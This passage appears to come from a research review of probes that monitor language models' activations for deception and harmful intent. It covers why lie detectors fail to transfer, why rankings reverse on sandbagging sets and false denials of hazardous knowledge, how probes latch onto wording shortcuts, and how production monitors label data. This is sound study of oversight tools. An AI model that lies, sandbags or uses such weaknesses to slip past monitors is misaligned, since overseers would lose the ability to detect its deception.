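The best of 16 independent useless probes would therefore score about 0.64 on average. On MASK's known facts, with about 200 replies, the same calculation gives 0.57, so luck can't explain a score of 0.697. But much of the improvement over the standard probe doesn't require a taxonomy. Reversing the sign of the standard probe's scores would raise its AUROC from 0.374 to 0.626, which is 78% of the improvement. Picking the best probe and knowing to reverse the sign both require labels, which a monitor in use doesn't have.

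Two further tests address these problems. In the first, the team split each dataset in half, picked the best taxonomy probe on one half and checked its rank on the other. It came first 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. In the second, the team generated synthetic data for each kind of deception by prompting a model to deceive in that way or not to. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard probe on 12.

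Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps. Natarajan and colleagues also conclude that a monitor could reach the higher figure without seeing the labels, but the synthetic test is too easy to establish that. Its labels record whether the model was told to deceive, as the probes' training labels do, while many of the real datasets involve pressure or incentives. Several kinds of deception, including evasion and hoaxes, were also easy for many probes besides the matching one.

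The probes' scores fell into fewer groups than the taxonomy has categories. Scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at about 0.85, while the counterfeit probe formed its own group. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the model has a small number of directions for deceptive intent. The wording of the instructions used to train the probes could also explain the groups. The dishonest instructions for forgery and counterfeits both ask for made-up evidence, so it would be strange if the model treated forgery as similar to a white lie but unlike a counterfeit. The honest instructions differ more, since one asks the model to admit what it can't verify and the other asks it to cite only real sources. Training several probes for each kind of deception, with reworded instructions, would show whether the groups come from the model or from the wording.

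### Near-perfect scores within each dataset

Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the remaining 20%. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. These nine may include MASK's known facts, where the standard probe did worse than guessing.

Probes could therefore decode nearly every labeler's distinction from Gemma's activations when tested on that labeler's own data. Each dataset probably has its own cues, and the activations contain enough information for a probe to pick them up. This explanation is much more likely than Gemma having each labeler's category, which would require about nine categories of deception, one for each dataset.

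One such cue may be visible in the standard probe's errors. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks about software problems with the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond to replies that are improper for the role, which would include the truth when the role calls for a lie. That would also explain an AUROC below 0.5.

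### When the ranking reverses

Moustafa and colleagues found larger reversals. They trained probes mainly on DolusChat and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench, using Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The table gives the AUROC for logistic regression at two depths in the model and the score of a probe trained and tested within each set.

| Kind of lie | One-fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through | Trained within the set, two-thirds through |
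|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong multiple-choice answers in harmful contexts | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The scores in the last column come from activations on a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive, so they aren't an exact ceiling for the other probes. They still show that information separating the lies from the honest replies is available in each set.

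The reversal is strongest for denials of hazardous knowledge. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes this set as one where both the lies and the honest replies deny knowledge, so their wording can't reveal which are lies. A denial is a lie if the model knows the answer.

That suggests a simple way the reversal could happen. Suppose the probe's score is −k, where k is 1 if the model has information that supports what it is reading and 0 if it doesn't. In DolusChat, truthful replies match the facts in the context (k = 1) and fabrications don't (k = 0), so lies score higher. Among the denials, the model is lying when it knows the answer (k = 1) and honest when it doesn't (k = 0), so lies score lower. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0 even though the model represents k the same way throughout and the probe never detected lying. The reversal therefore doesn't require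 opposite representations of the two kinds of lie, though nobody has checked whether Mistral's activations work like this.

An experiment by the research group EleutherAI shows how strong such a cue can be. The group picked 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. It paired all 120 with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. Other language models could tell the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76, although the replies were identical. Whether one of these models could answer the question predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The denial was more likely to be false when the question was easy, so a probe could do well on such a set by detecting easy questions.

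The multiple-choice lies reverse differently, at only one of the two layers. Probes trained on the same data had an AUROC of 0.64 at the earlier layer and 0.31 at the later one. If a reversal showed how the model represents a kind of lie, the conclusion would depend on which layer the researcher chose.

#### Fabrications, omissions and exaggerations

Moustafa and colleagues also trained separate probes on DolusChat's fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. No type was best overall. At the earlier layer, exaggerations gave the best results on the convincing game, fabrications on the multiple-choice lies and omissions on the false denials. At the later layer, fabrications were best on the convincing game and omissions on both harmful-context sets. For the secret about the user's gender, training without DolusChat worked best at both layers. The team did no significance tests, so some of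 these rankings may be due to chance.

Mixing all three types of deception never gave the best result, which is surprising if they share a signal, because the mixture should bring it out. But the three types come with different replies, so the mixture also combines any incidental cues each type has.

Sparse autoencoder features did not improve the probes in a comparison on Gemma 2 27B, though they could in principle have separated lying from everything around it. Logistic regression on ordinary activations had AUROCs of 0.67, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.35 on the four sets, in the order of the table, compared with 0.67, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.31 on 131,072 sparse features. The team tested only one layer. The reversal on false denials was also much weaker in Gemma than in Mistral, so it isn't a fixed property of that kind of lie.

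### Text the model did not write

Many deception probes are trained on off-policy text, which the probed model didn't write, rather than on the model's own (on-policy) replies. A model may process a lie that someone else wrote for it differently from a lie it is producing itself, so off-policy training could teach a probe the wrong distinction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) cites a study of off-policy training data by Kirch and colleagues as evidence that probes can fail because they rely on correlations specific to a dataset.

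Training on a model's own lies was not enough to make lie detectors generalize well, which suggests that off-policy text is not the main problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used on-policy lies from 12 settings. Instead of training probes, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie, which gave the detectors far more flexibility than a linear probe has. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds, the AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning.

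Surface similarity predicted probe transfer better than the categories used by Hopkins and colleagues did. Training a probe on one kind of false claim of inability helped it detect deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The researchers suggest that their human taxonomy may not match what the models represent.

*Telling FIBS* gives evidence that off-policy text needn't prevent transfer if the training set is varied and its obvious shortcuts have been removed. Each probed model wrote at most 3% of the 163,016 training transcripts, yet the paper reports that its probes detect sabotage effectively. To keep the probes from using authorship as a shortcut, the dataset includes off-policy text in the same settings as on-policy lies. It also balances the labels exactly and controls for length and the number of messages.

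How well a probe transfers may depend more on whether the model was told to lie than on who wrote the words. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write replies either under an instruction to deceive or with only an incentive to do so. Probes trained on the spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones. Probes trained on the instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on the spontaneous ones.

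The gap was much wider when the probes also had to distinguish fabrications from omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous lies correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but over 99% of honest replies.

Luikham labeled the instructed replies by their instruction but had a language model label the spontaneous ones by their content. A probe trained on the instruction-based labels can succeed by detecting the instruction, which is missing in the spontaneous setting. Luikham mentions a similar possibility, that less tidy labels made the probes trained on spontaneous replies rely less on features of the setting.

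The directions for the two settings were still partly aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Adding or subtracting either direction also changed how deceptive the model was in the other setting. But the directions that steered the model best came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.60).

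### Is there a shared truth direction?

Poor transfer doesn't prove that a model has no shared representation. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler examined the finding that truth probes can fail on negated sentences. They found that several models separate true and false statements in a two-dimensional space. One dimension tracks truth, and the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

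A simplified version shows how this can defeat a probe. Let τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations contain both τ and the product τp, and a probe gives them weights a and b:

s = aτ + bτp = τ(a + bp)

In affirmative sentences, τ and τp are identical, so training on these sentences alone can't distinguish a from b, even though the shared direction is already present. The score is τ(a + b), and the probe works. In negated sentences the score is τ(a − b), which reverses the ranking if b is larger than a. When the training data includes both kinds equally, b helps in one half and hurts in the other, so training favors a.

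Bürger and colleagues' detector was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more realistic lies. Moustafa and colleagues tried a probe based on the same idea of allowing for negation. At the later layer, it had an AUROC of 0.80 on the convincing game and 0.15 on false denials. Both scores were close to those of ordinary logistic regression, so allowing for negation did not fix the reversal on false denials.

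More varied training data may have the same effect for other confounds. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred much more reliably. They conclude that the same boundary may separate true from false across tasks.

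Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific truth directions coexist. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others, but mostly failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, and on a set that Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them, which they take as proof that a general direction exists.

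But a joint probe can succeed without any shared category. Suppose lies differ from honest replies only along one dimension in the first dataset and only along another in the second. A probe with weights (1, 1) separates lies from honest replies perfectly in both datasets by adding two unrelated directions. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility because directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased a smaller model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

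The expectation-inverted set puts true and false sentences after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and labels the true ones as lies because they go against what the user expects. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Labeling the true sentences honest instead would have reversed every weight and given an AUROC of about 0.72 from the same activations, so the probe's failure here comes from the labeling rule alone.

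To fit both this set and the ordinary ones, the joint probe has to rank true sentences as honest in some contexts and as lies in another. A single truth feature can't do that, so the probe must also use information about the context. Its success shows that the activations contain enough information to apply the researchers' rule, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses that rule.

Testing a probe on a kind of lie left out of its training is more informative. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.74 in the base model, before it was trained to be a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training made the model represent sycophantic lies less like other untruths. This is a claim about the model, and it is better supported than most in this area because the same pattern appeared in several models.

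They also found that a measure of similarity between two probes predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The measure weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it, which makes it equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores closely match those of a good probe will also be good, so this result explains less about transfer than it seems to.

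### Choosing what the probe can see

Another way to look for a shared signal is to hide part of the activation from the probe. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other sets. In the first, a model acting as a trader reports on its use of insider information. In the second, the trader is asked to confirm that it used none. The third is about sandbagging. The probes had AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606, respectively.

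The team then described each activation by its position along 100 principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most. They added components to the probe one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on the new set. With 8 to 15 components, probes trained only on role-playing reached an AUROC of 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained directly on those sets.

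Scoring on held-out replies removed the element of luck, but the search still used labels from the new set. Like Natarajan and colleagues' best-per-dataset figure, its result therefore shows what is possible with those labels. The selected components also give little support for a single deception signal. In Yoo and Skapars's list, the two insider-trading sets share no selected component, so no component appears for all three sets. One component that appears for two of the sets mainly contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status.

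To choose components without the labels, the team had a language model read the training examples at each end of a component and rate how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. One of the top-rated components contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. A probe limited to 19 such components closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading reports, reaching 0.881, but only 25% of the gap on sandbagging, reaching 0.662. This suggests that human ideas about deception, as learned by a language model, can help find directions that transfer. But the method favors components that make sense to people, so its success can't show that the probed model organizes deception as people do.

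Mahadik and Skapars restricted the probe's input in a different way. They had small Llama models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact-checker. Without using labels, they found that the two groups separated along the direction in which the characters' activations varied most. Probes that used only the top three directions of variation generally transferred better between datasets than probes on full activations, though they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The clean separation is unsurprising, because Mahadik and Skapars had chosen characters at opposite ends of the distinction they were looking for. They leave open whether the groups are real states of the model or products of how they built the directions.

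### Three explanations for failed transfer

Natarajan et al. and Moustafa et al. both conclude that deception isn't a single category inside a model. If a model has several categories of deception, we shouldn't expect a probe trained on one to detect another. But failed transfer is weak evidence for several categories, because a probe that learned an incidental cue would also fail to transfer.

Such cues clearly exist. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe tracked a formatting instruction, the standard probe seems to respond to roles, and Hopkins and colleagues' detectors transferred between settings that looked alike. Changing the components a probe could use raised its score on sandbagging by more than 0.2 with the same model and training labels. If the model has a single category of deception that cues like these obscure, that would explain much of the evidence. It would less easily explain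 Hopkins and colleagues' finding that adding more kinds of lies to the training data didn't improve transfer to new ones.

The labels themselves could also be inconsistent. Hopkins and colleagues had a language model recheck their labels, and about 25% changed. Cooney and colleagues report errors in the harmful-context sets that Moustafa and colleagues used. Random errors can't be the main cause on Natarajan and colleagues' datasets, though. If a share e of the labels in each group is wrong at random, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only

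(1 − e)² + e(1 − e) = 1 − e

because it wins every pair in which both labels are right and, on average, half of those in which one is wrong. A score of 0.993 leaves room for errors in only about 0.7% of labels. Consistent differences between labeling rules are another matter. A probe can learn each rule perfectly and then fail on a dataset that uses a different one, as the expectation-inverted set shows.

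Incidental cues and differences between labeling rules are therefore the best-supported explanations for the failures, and a researcher would have to remove both before a failure could count as evidence that the model has several categories of deception. The researcher could collect on-policy replies for several kinds of deception, label them all by a single rule, and balance their length, format, roles and question difficulty. The next step would be to train probes on all the kinds but one and test them on the remaining kind. If the probes still failed consistently, it would be reasonable to conclude that the model treats that kind differently.

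### Monitors that follow an operator's definition

A company that only needs a monitor to reproduce the company's own labels may not care how the model divides up deception. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that such a company train separate probes for the kinds of deception that matter most to it. The within-dataset scores suggest this can work very well when new replies resemble the labeled ones.

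Cooney and colleagues' "weak hope" for lie detectors is that a detector can be useful as one tool among many, even if it responds to general misbehavior that goes along with lying. On this view, a probe can use an incidental cue as long as the cue remains reliable.

A company can define deception broadly enough to cover cases that nobody foresaw, for instance as any attempt to mislead a user, but the probe learns from its training examples, not from the definition. Nobody can pick the matching probe in advance for a new kind of deception, so Natarajan and colleagues' figure of 0.721 is a better guide than 0.797. Even 0.721 may be optimistic, since the team chose the pair using examples from three of the ten datasets. If the ranking reverses, as it did for false denials, reviewers who start with the highest-scoring replies will reach the lies last.

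Running many probes at once covers more cases but raises more false alarms. If sixteen independent probes each flag 1% of honest replies, together they flag

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

Correlated probes would raise fewer false alarms, but they would also add less coverage. Thresholds can also be set incorrectly. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 probe. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

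Cooney and colleagues also ran something close to a test on unforeseen cases. They compared how well detectors worked on lies that a prompt had asked for and on lies that models had learned through training. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies. On prompted lies, the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On trained lies, a probe built with the standard instructions fell to 0.52, barely above guessing, and a probe that reads the model's activations after a question about whether it lied fell to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had used that reasoning to verify the lies.

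EleutherAI reached a similar view after a month-long lie-detection competition in July 2026. All five linear probes it tested afterward had significantly reversed rankings on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Its final entry relied mainly on a language model that checked the claims in each reply, and used a linear probe only when the transcript involved tools and contained no claims to check. The group now suggests using several narrow probes, such as one for detecting factually wrong replies, and letting another system decide when each is relevant.

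Some unforeseen cases are hard because the company hasn't settled what counts as deception either. If a model says it doesn't know how to make a toxin when it does, that is a lie by most of the rules in these datasets, but a company might prefer the lie to an answer. The company has to decide whether it wants an alarm in such a case, because a probe can't determine that. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) warns that a monitor for concealed knowledge could also be used against honest refusals.

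The company's definition isn't enough for other purposes. Cooney and colleagues' "strong hope" is that a detector could support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. They think this is well out of reach for current methods. A probe that only reproduces someone's labels can't establish such a claim, because the claim is about the model's own beliefs.

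## Probes for harmful intent

Companies also use probes to catch harmful requests, and "harmful intent" is as hard to define as deception. The term can mean that a request concerns a dangerous topic, that the user wants to hurt someone, that helping would probably lead to harm, that the request breaks the provider's rules, or that the model would refuse it.

The intent behind a request often doesn't match its topic, the harm an answer could cause, or the model's decision to refuse. A criminal, a novelist and a trainee at a bank could all ask how people launder money. Someone who asks for a former partner's new address may be planning violence, although the topic is ordinary. A would-be poisoner may ask about a substance that turns out to be safe. Models also refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones.

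A dataset of obviously harmful and obviously innocent requests can't show which of these meanings a probe has learned. Asking how to build a bomb is harmful in nearly every sense and asking how to bake a cake is harmful in none, so a probe could tell them apart using any of the five distinctions.

### Three requests under two taxonomies

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a language model that screens prompts for other models. Its developers used one list of harm categories for training and a different list, RU-categories, for one of the tests. Here is how three requests would fall under each:

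| Request | Training categories | RU-categories |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on methods of self-harm | Self-harm | Self-harm |
| Help with laundering money | Financial crime | Non-violent crime |
| The full text of a copyrighted novel | None | Copyright infringement |

If a probe outputs only "harmful" or "harmless", it doesn't matter which category money laundering belongs to. The novel's label still depends on the list used, because the novel is a violation under one list and matches nothing in the other. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* states that its taxonomy "encodes one deployment policy" and is not a claim about harm in general. It adds that what counts as unsafe in categories such as politics and religion is a product decision.

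Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used three other taxonomies, with 13, 14 and 19 categories. They built pairs of examples with the same content but different policy clauses, one that the content violates and one that it doesn't. A probe that only detected dangerous content would give both examples in a pair the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The probes did better on larger models in all five model families tested, so the probes must have been using the clause as well as the content.

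This resembles the comparison of UD and SUD, except that the clause is part of the prompt, so changing it changes the activations as well as the label. The prompt also asks whether the content violates the clause, so the probe may detect the model's answer to that question rather than a judgment the model would make without being asked.

No one appears to have published a study that trains separate probes on the same prompts labeled under two harm policies. The experiment would be fairly simple, because two teams could label the prompts, each following its own policy.

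### Disagreement among labelers

Even people who follow the same instructions can disagree about what is harmful. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains over 2.5 million safety ratings of chatbot conversations from almost 300 people. It keeps each person's ratings separate and includes their demographic details, so researchers can study how groups differ. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that judgments about images with text also depend on culture and context.

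Language models now do much of the labeling, and they disagree too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, had three models judge whether replies were safe. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each call half of the replies unsafe, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8.

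The judges' average kappa was 0.89 for requests that mixed languages, but 0.44 for conversations in which a user pressed the model to agree. In those conversations, the two general-purpose judges had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, but only 0.24 and 0.28 with Llama Guard, a model built for moderation. The judges may have defined "unsafe" differently. Kappa is also unstable when unsafe replies are rare, and one check of this scenario found only two in 200.

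Researchers often drop the disputed cases. For datasets with human votes, Wu and Wei treated a clause as violated if most annotators voted for that category and as not violated if nobody did. They left out clauses with only a minority of votes. This gives cleaner labels, but it removes the examples that would best show whose boundary a probe follows.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

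Refusal is the easiest of the five distinctions to isolate, because researchers can observe whether a model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted requests into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it.

They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat models add formatting tokens after the request. At each position, they checked whether the two unusual groups were closer to the refused harmful requests or to the accepted harmless ones.

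At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse.

Zhao and colleagues took a difference of means at each place to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either one to the activations for a harmless request made the model refuse it, so this intervention couldn't show that the directions did different things.

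They therefore designed a test in which recognizing harm and using words of refusal lead to opposite answers. After describing what a user wanted, they asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". These were the typical results:

| What the user wants | Normal answer | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
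| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction is the more informative of the two. Adding it made the model refuse ordinary requests but answer "Certainly" here, so it cannot simply be promoting words of refusal.

Adding the refusal direction gave "No" for both the cake and the bomb, as one would expect if it promotes words like "No". Zhao and colleagues take the "No" for the cake as a sign that the model's judgment of harm didn't change, but a push toward "No" could also have hidden a change. In the comments on a post about the study, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't really refusing. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may produce refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

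The experiment separates refusal from harmfulness but doesn't divide harmfulness further. Making a bomb differs from making a cake in topic, likely purpose, consequences and status under almost any policy.

#### One kind of harm or several?

The post also reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This could mean that a model represents several kinds of harm separately, all of which can lead to the same refusal.

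The wording of the prompts is a simpler explanation for part of this. Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo 1*, computed directions for seven categories of harm at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. The categories never merged. The directions for violence and several kinds of crime stayed close together, while the direction for privacy violations stayed well apart. But some of this arrangement was already present before training began, when the model could not have had any concept of harm, so it must have come at least partly from the words in each category's prompts.

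Refusal may not be a single thing either. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes a study that extracted directions for eleven categories of refusal. All of them produced refusals about equally well and differed mainly in how the model worded the refusal. A probe that distinguishes those categories might only be detecting how the model will phrase its refusal.

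#### Predicting the reply

A monitor can detect harmful requests or predict harmful replies, which are different tasks. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each, using activations from before the model began its reply. In one example, a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused. The probe for harmful requests correctly gave a high score of 0.998, and the probe for unsafe replies correctly gave a low score of 0.069.

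The second probe had an AUROC of 0.983 on this model and 0.889 to 0.938 on three others. When the team tested it only on harmful requests to Llama, it still scored 0.973, so it was detecting more than whether a request was harmful. Its labels came from other language models' judgments of the replies, so it could also have learned any errors those judges shared.

### Wording shortcuts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes for malicious requests rely on wording. They trained probes on harmful requests from public datasets and on everyday instructions. On held-out examples from the same datasets, the probes were about 99% accurate, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate.

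The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each malicious request while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, but it rose to 96.0% when GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless requests. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns of instruction. The probes had also learned alarming words, since they flagged as malicious 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

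The false alarms are strong evidence of a shortcut, but the recovery after rephrasing is harder to interpret. The team rephrased only harmless requests, so a probe that treated every rephrased sentence as harmless would have done just as well. Rephrasing the harmful requests in the same way would have ruled this out.

The probes also missed most harmful requests from new datasets. Probes trained on one of two collections caught between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a third collection. These figures depend on the threshold as well as on how well the probes rank harmful requests above harmless ones. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on several datasets and tested them on one they had left out. On HarmBench, their basic probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.81, which measures only the ranking. The two experiments differ in other ways, but narrow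 training data and a badly placed threshold may explain some of the drop that Wang and colleagues found.

#### Do the activations contain more than wording?

Maruyama and Pace found high AUROCs even near the start of Olmo's training. Rewriting the test prompts with different vocabulary lowered some of these early scores from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. On Wang and colleagues' harmful requests and harmless versions of them, scores were close to chance for the untrained model and generally rose with training. This suggests that the model does learn something relevant to harm, but that ordinary test sets obscure this learning because probes can identify the harmful prompts by their wording.

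On requests from an outside source, Li and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, while a classifier based on weighted word counts scored 0.607. Word choice alone therefore can't explain how well the probes did.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) concludes that its probes extract the concept of harmfulness, because probes trained on prompts inserted into templates worked nearly as well as probes trained on the model's actual messages. The probes therefore probably don't rely on message formatting, but instead of harmfulness, they could be detecting alarming words that appear in both training sets.

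David and Fomin show that adding an instruction can improve a probe even when the instruction doesn't mention harm. They followed each request with an instruction telling the model to classify it, then read the activation at the end of the instruction. With Llama, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points. Asking for "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, raised it by 3.6. Naming the real categories did help at a very low false alarm rate. They claim only that asking for a classification makes the labels easier to read across datasets, not that their probes detect true harmfulness.

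Better-matched training data is a more direct remedy. Wu and Wei had a language model write pairs of requests that differ in only a few words. In one pair, the first request asks which home printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes, and the second replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". They also tracked words that kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless requests, and used them in the other kind in later pairs. A probe trained on such pairs has far fewer shortcuts, though its labels still reflect someone's view of which requests are harmful.

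### Labels for production probes

For Google's Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts selected and labeled short attack requests and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues give "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" as an example of an attack. A question about how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach is a hard negative. A security tester with a website owner's permission could ask the SQL injection question, so the label can't be based on the user's intent alone.

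Kramár and colleagues used a different criterion for another test set. A language model rewrote attack requests as stories, which might have made some of them harmless, so the team used an automated check that the response was harmful. A probe can therefore be scored against two definitions of an attack in one evaluation, one based on the request and one partly based on the reply. The team also suspects that labeling errors explain some of the poor scores.

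The company's priorities affect the boundary even after the labels are fixed. To choose the threshold, the team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a hard negative. With different weights, a score that now raises an alarm could pass.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a more automated labeling process at Reflection AI. A language model divides each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and another step labels each chunk separately. When the model in the conversation refuses a harmful request, the request counts as harmful and the refusal as harmless. The training set has about 1.04 million labeled chunks, 22% of them harmful.

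A language model labels each chunk by working through a fixed series of questions about the company's policy. Under that policy, defensive work is always acceptable, deploying a worm is never acceptable, and scanning a network is harmful only if the purpose is offensive or malicious. When an answer is uncertain, the model moves to more specific questions or follows both possible answers. It assigns a label only if every path leads to the same verdict.

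Chunks without a verdict count toward neither the training loss nor the test results. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks that could be clearly classified under the policy. It is unknown how the probe classifies the rest, which are the chunks reasonable reviewers would be most likely to disagree about.

With this system, a company that changed its policy could edit the questions, relabel the same conversations and train a new probe. The Reflection AI team wants to avoid retraining by building probes that accept a written description of what to detect.

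### When a policy has no counterpart in the model

A probe can enforce a category that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model's activations record whether a request involves an attack technique (t = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and whether the user claims to have permission (a = 1 if so, otherwise 0). One company bans attack techniques unless the user claims permission. Another bans them outright. Each could use a linear probe that raises an alarm when its score is above zero:

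first company: s = t − a − 0.5

second company: s = t − 0.5

The first probe's score is positive only when t = 1 and a = 0, and the second probe's score is positive whenever t = 1. Both probes use the same activations, and each probe's output matches its company's policy perfectly. This doesn't require the model to have a category for "banned by the first company", just as a speed camera can enforce a 30 mph limit although nothing about a car changes at 30.

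The policy has to depend on something the probe can detect in the activations. If the first company accepted only users who had signed a contract, and the conversation didn't mention the contract, no probe could apply the rule reliably. A probe might learn to detect a professional tone instead.

Zhao and colleagues' own monitor, Latent Guard, instead relies on the harmfulness distinction they found in the model. It classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues report that it was 75% accurate on one set of persuasively worded harmful requests to Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for a version of Llama Guard. It also kept working after further training had taught models to accept harmful requests.

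The model's own distinction between harmful and harmless requests is worth using when it matches what a company wants to stop. It would be much less useful to a company that also bans requests for political advice or long passages from novels, because the model may not represent those requests as harmful. The company would need a probe trained on its own labels to enforce those rules.
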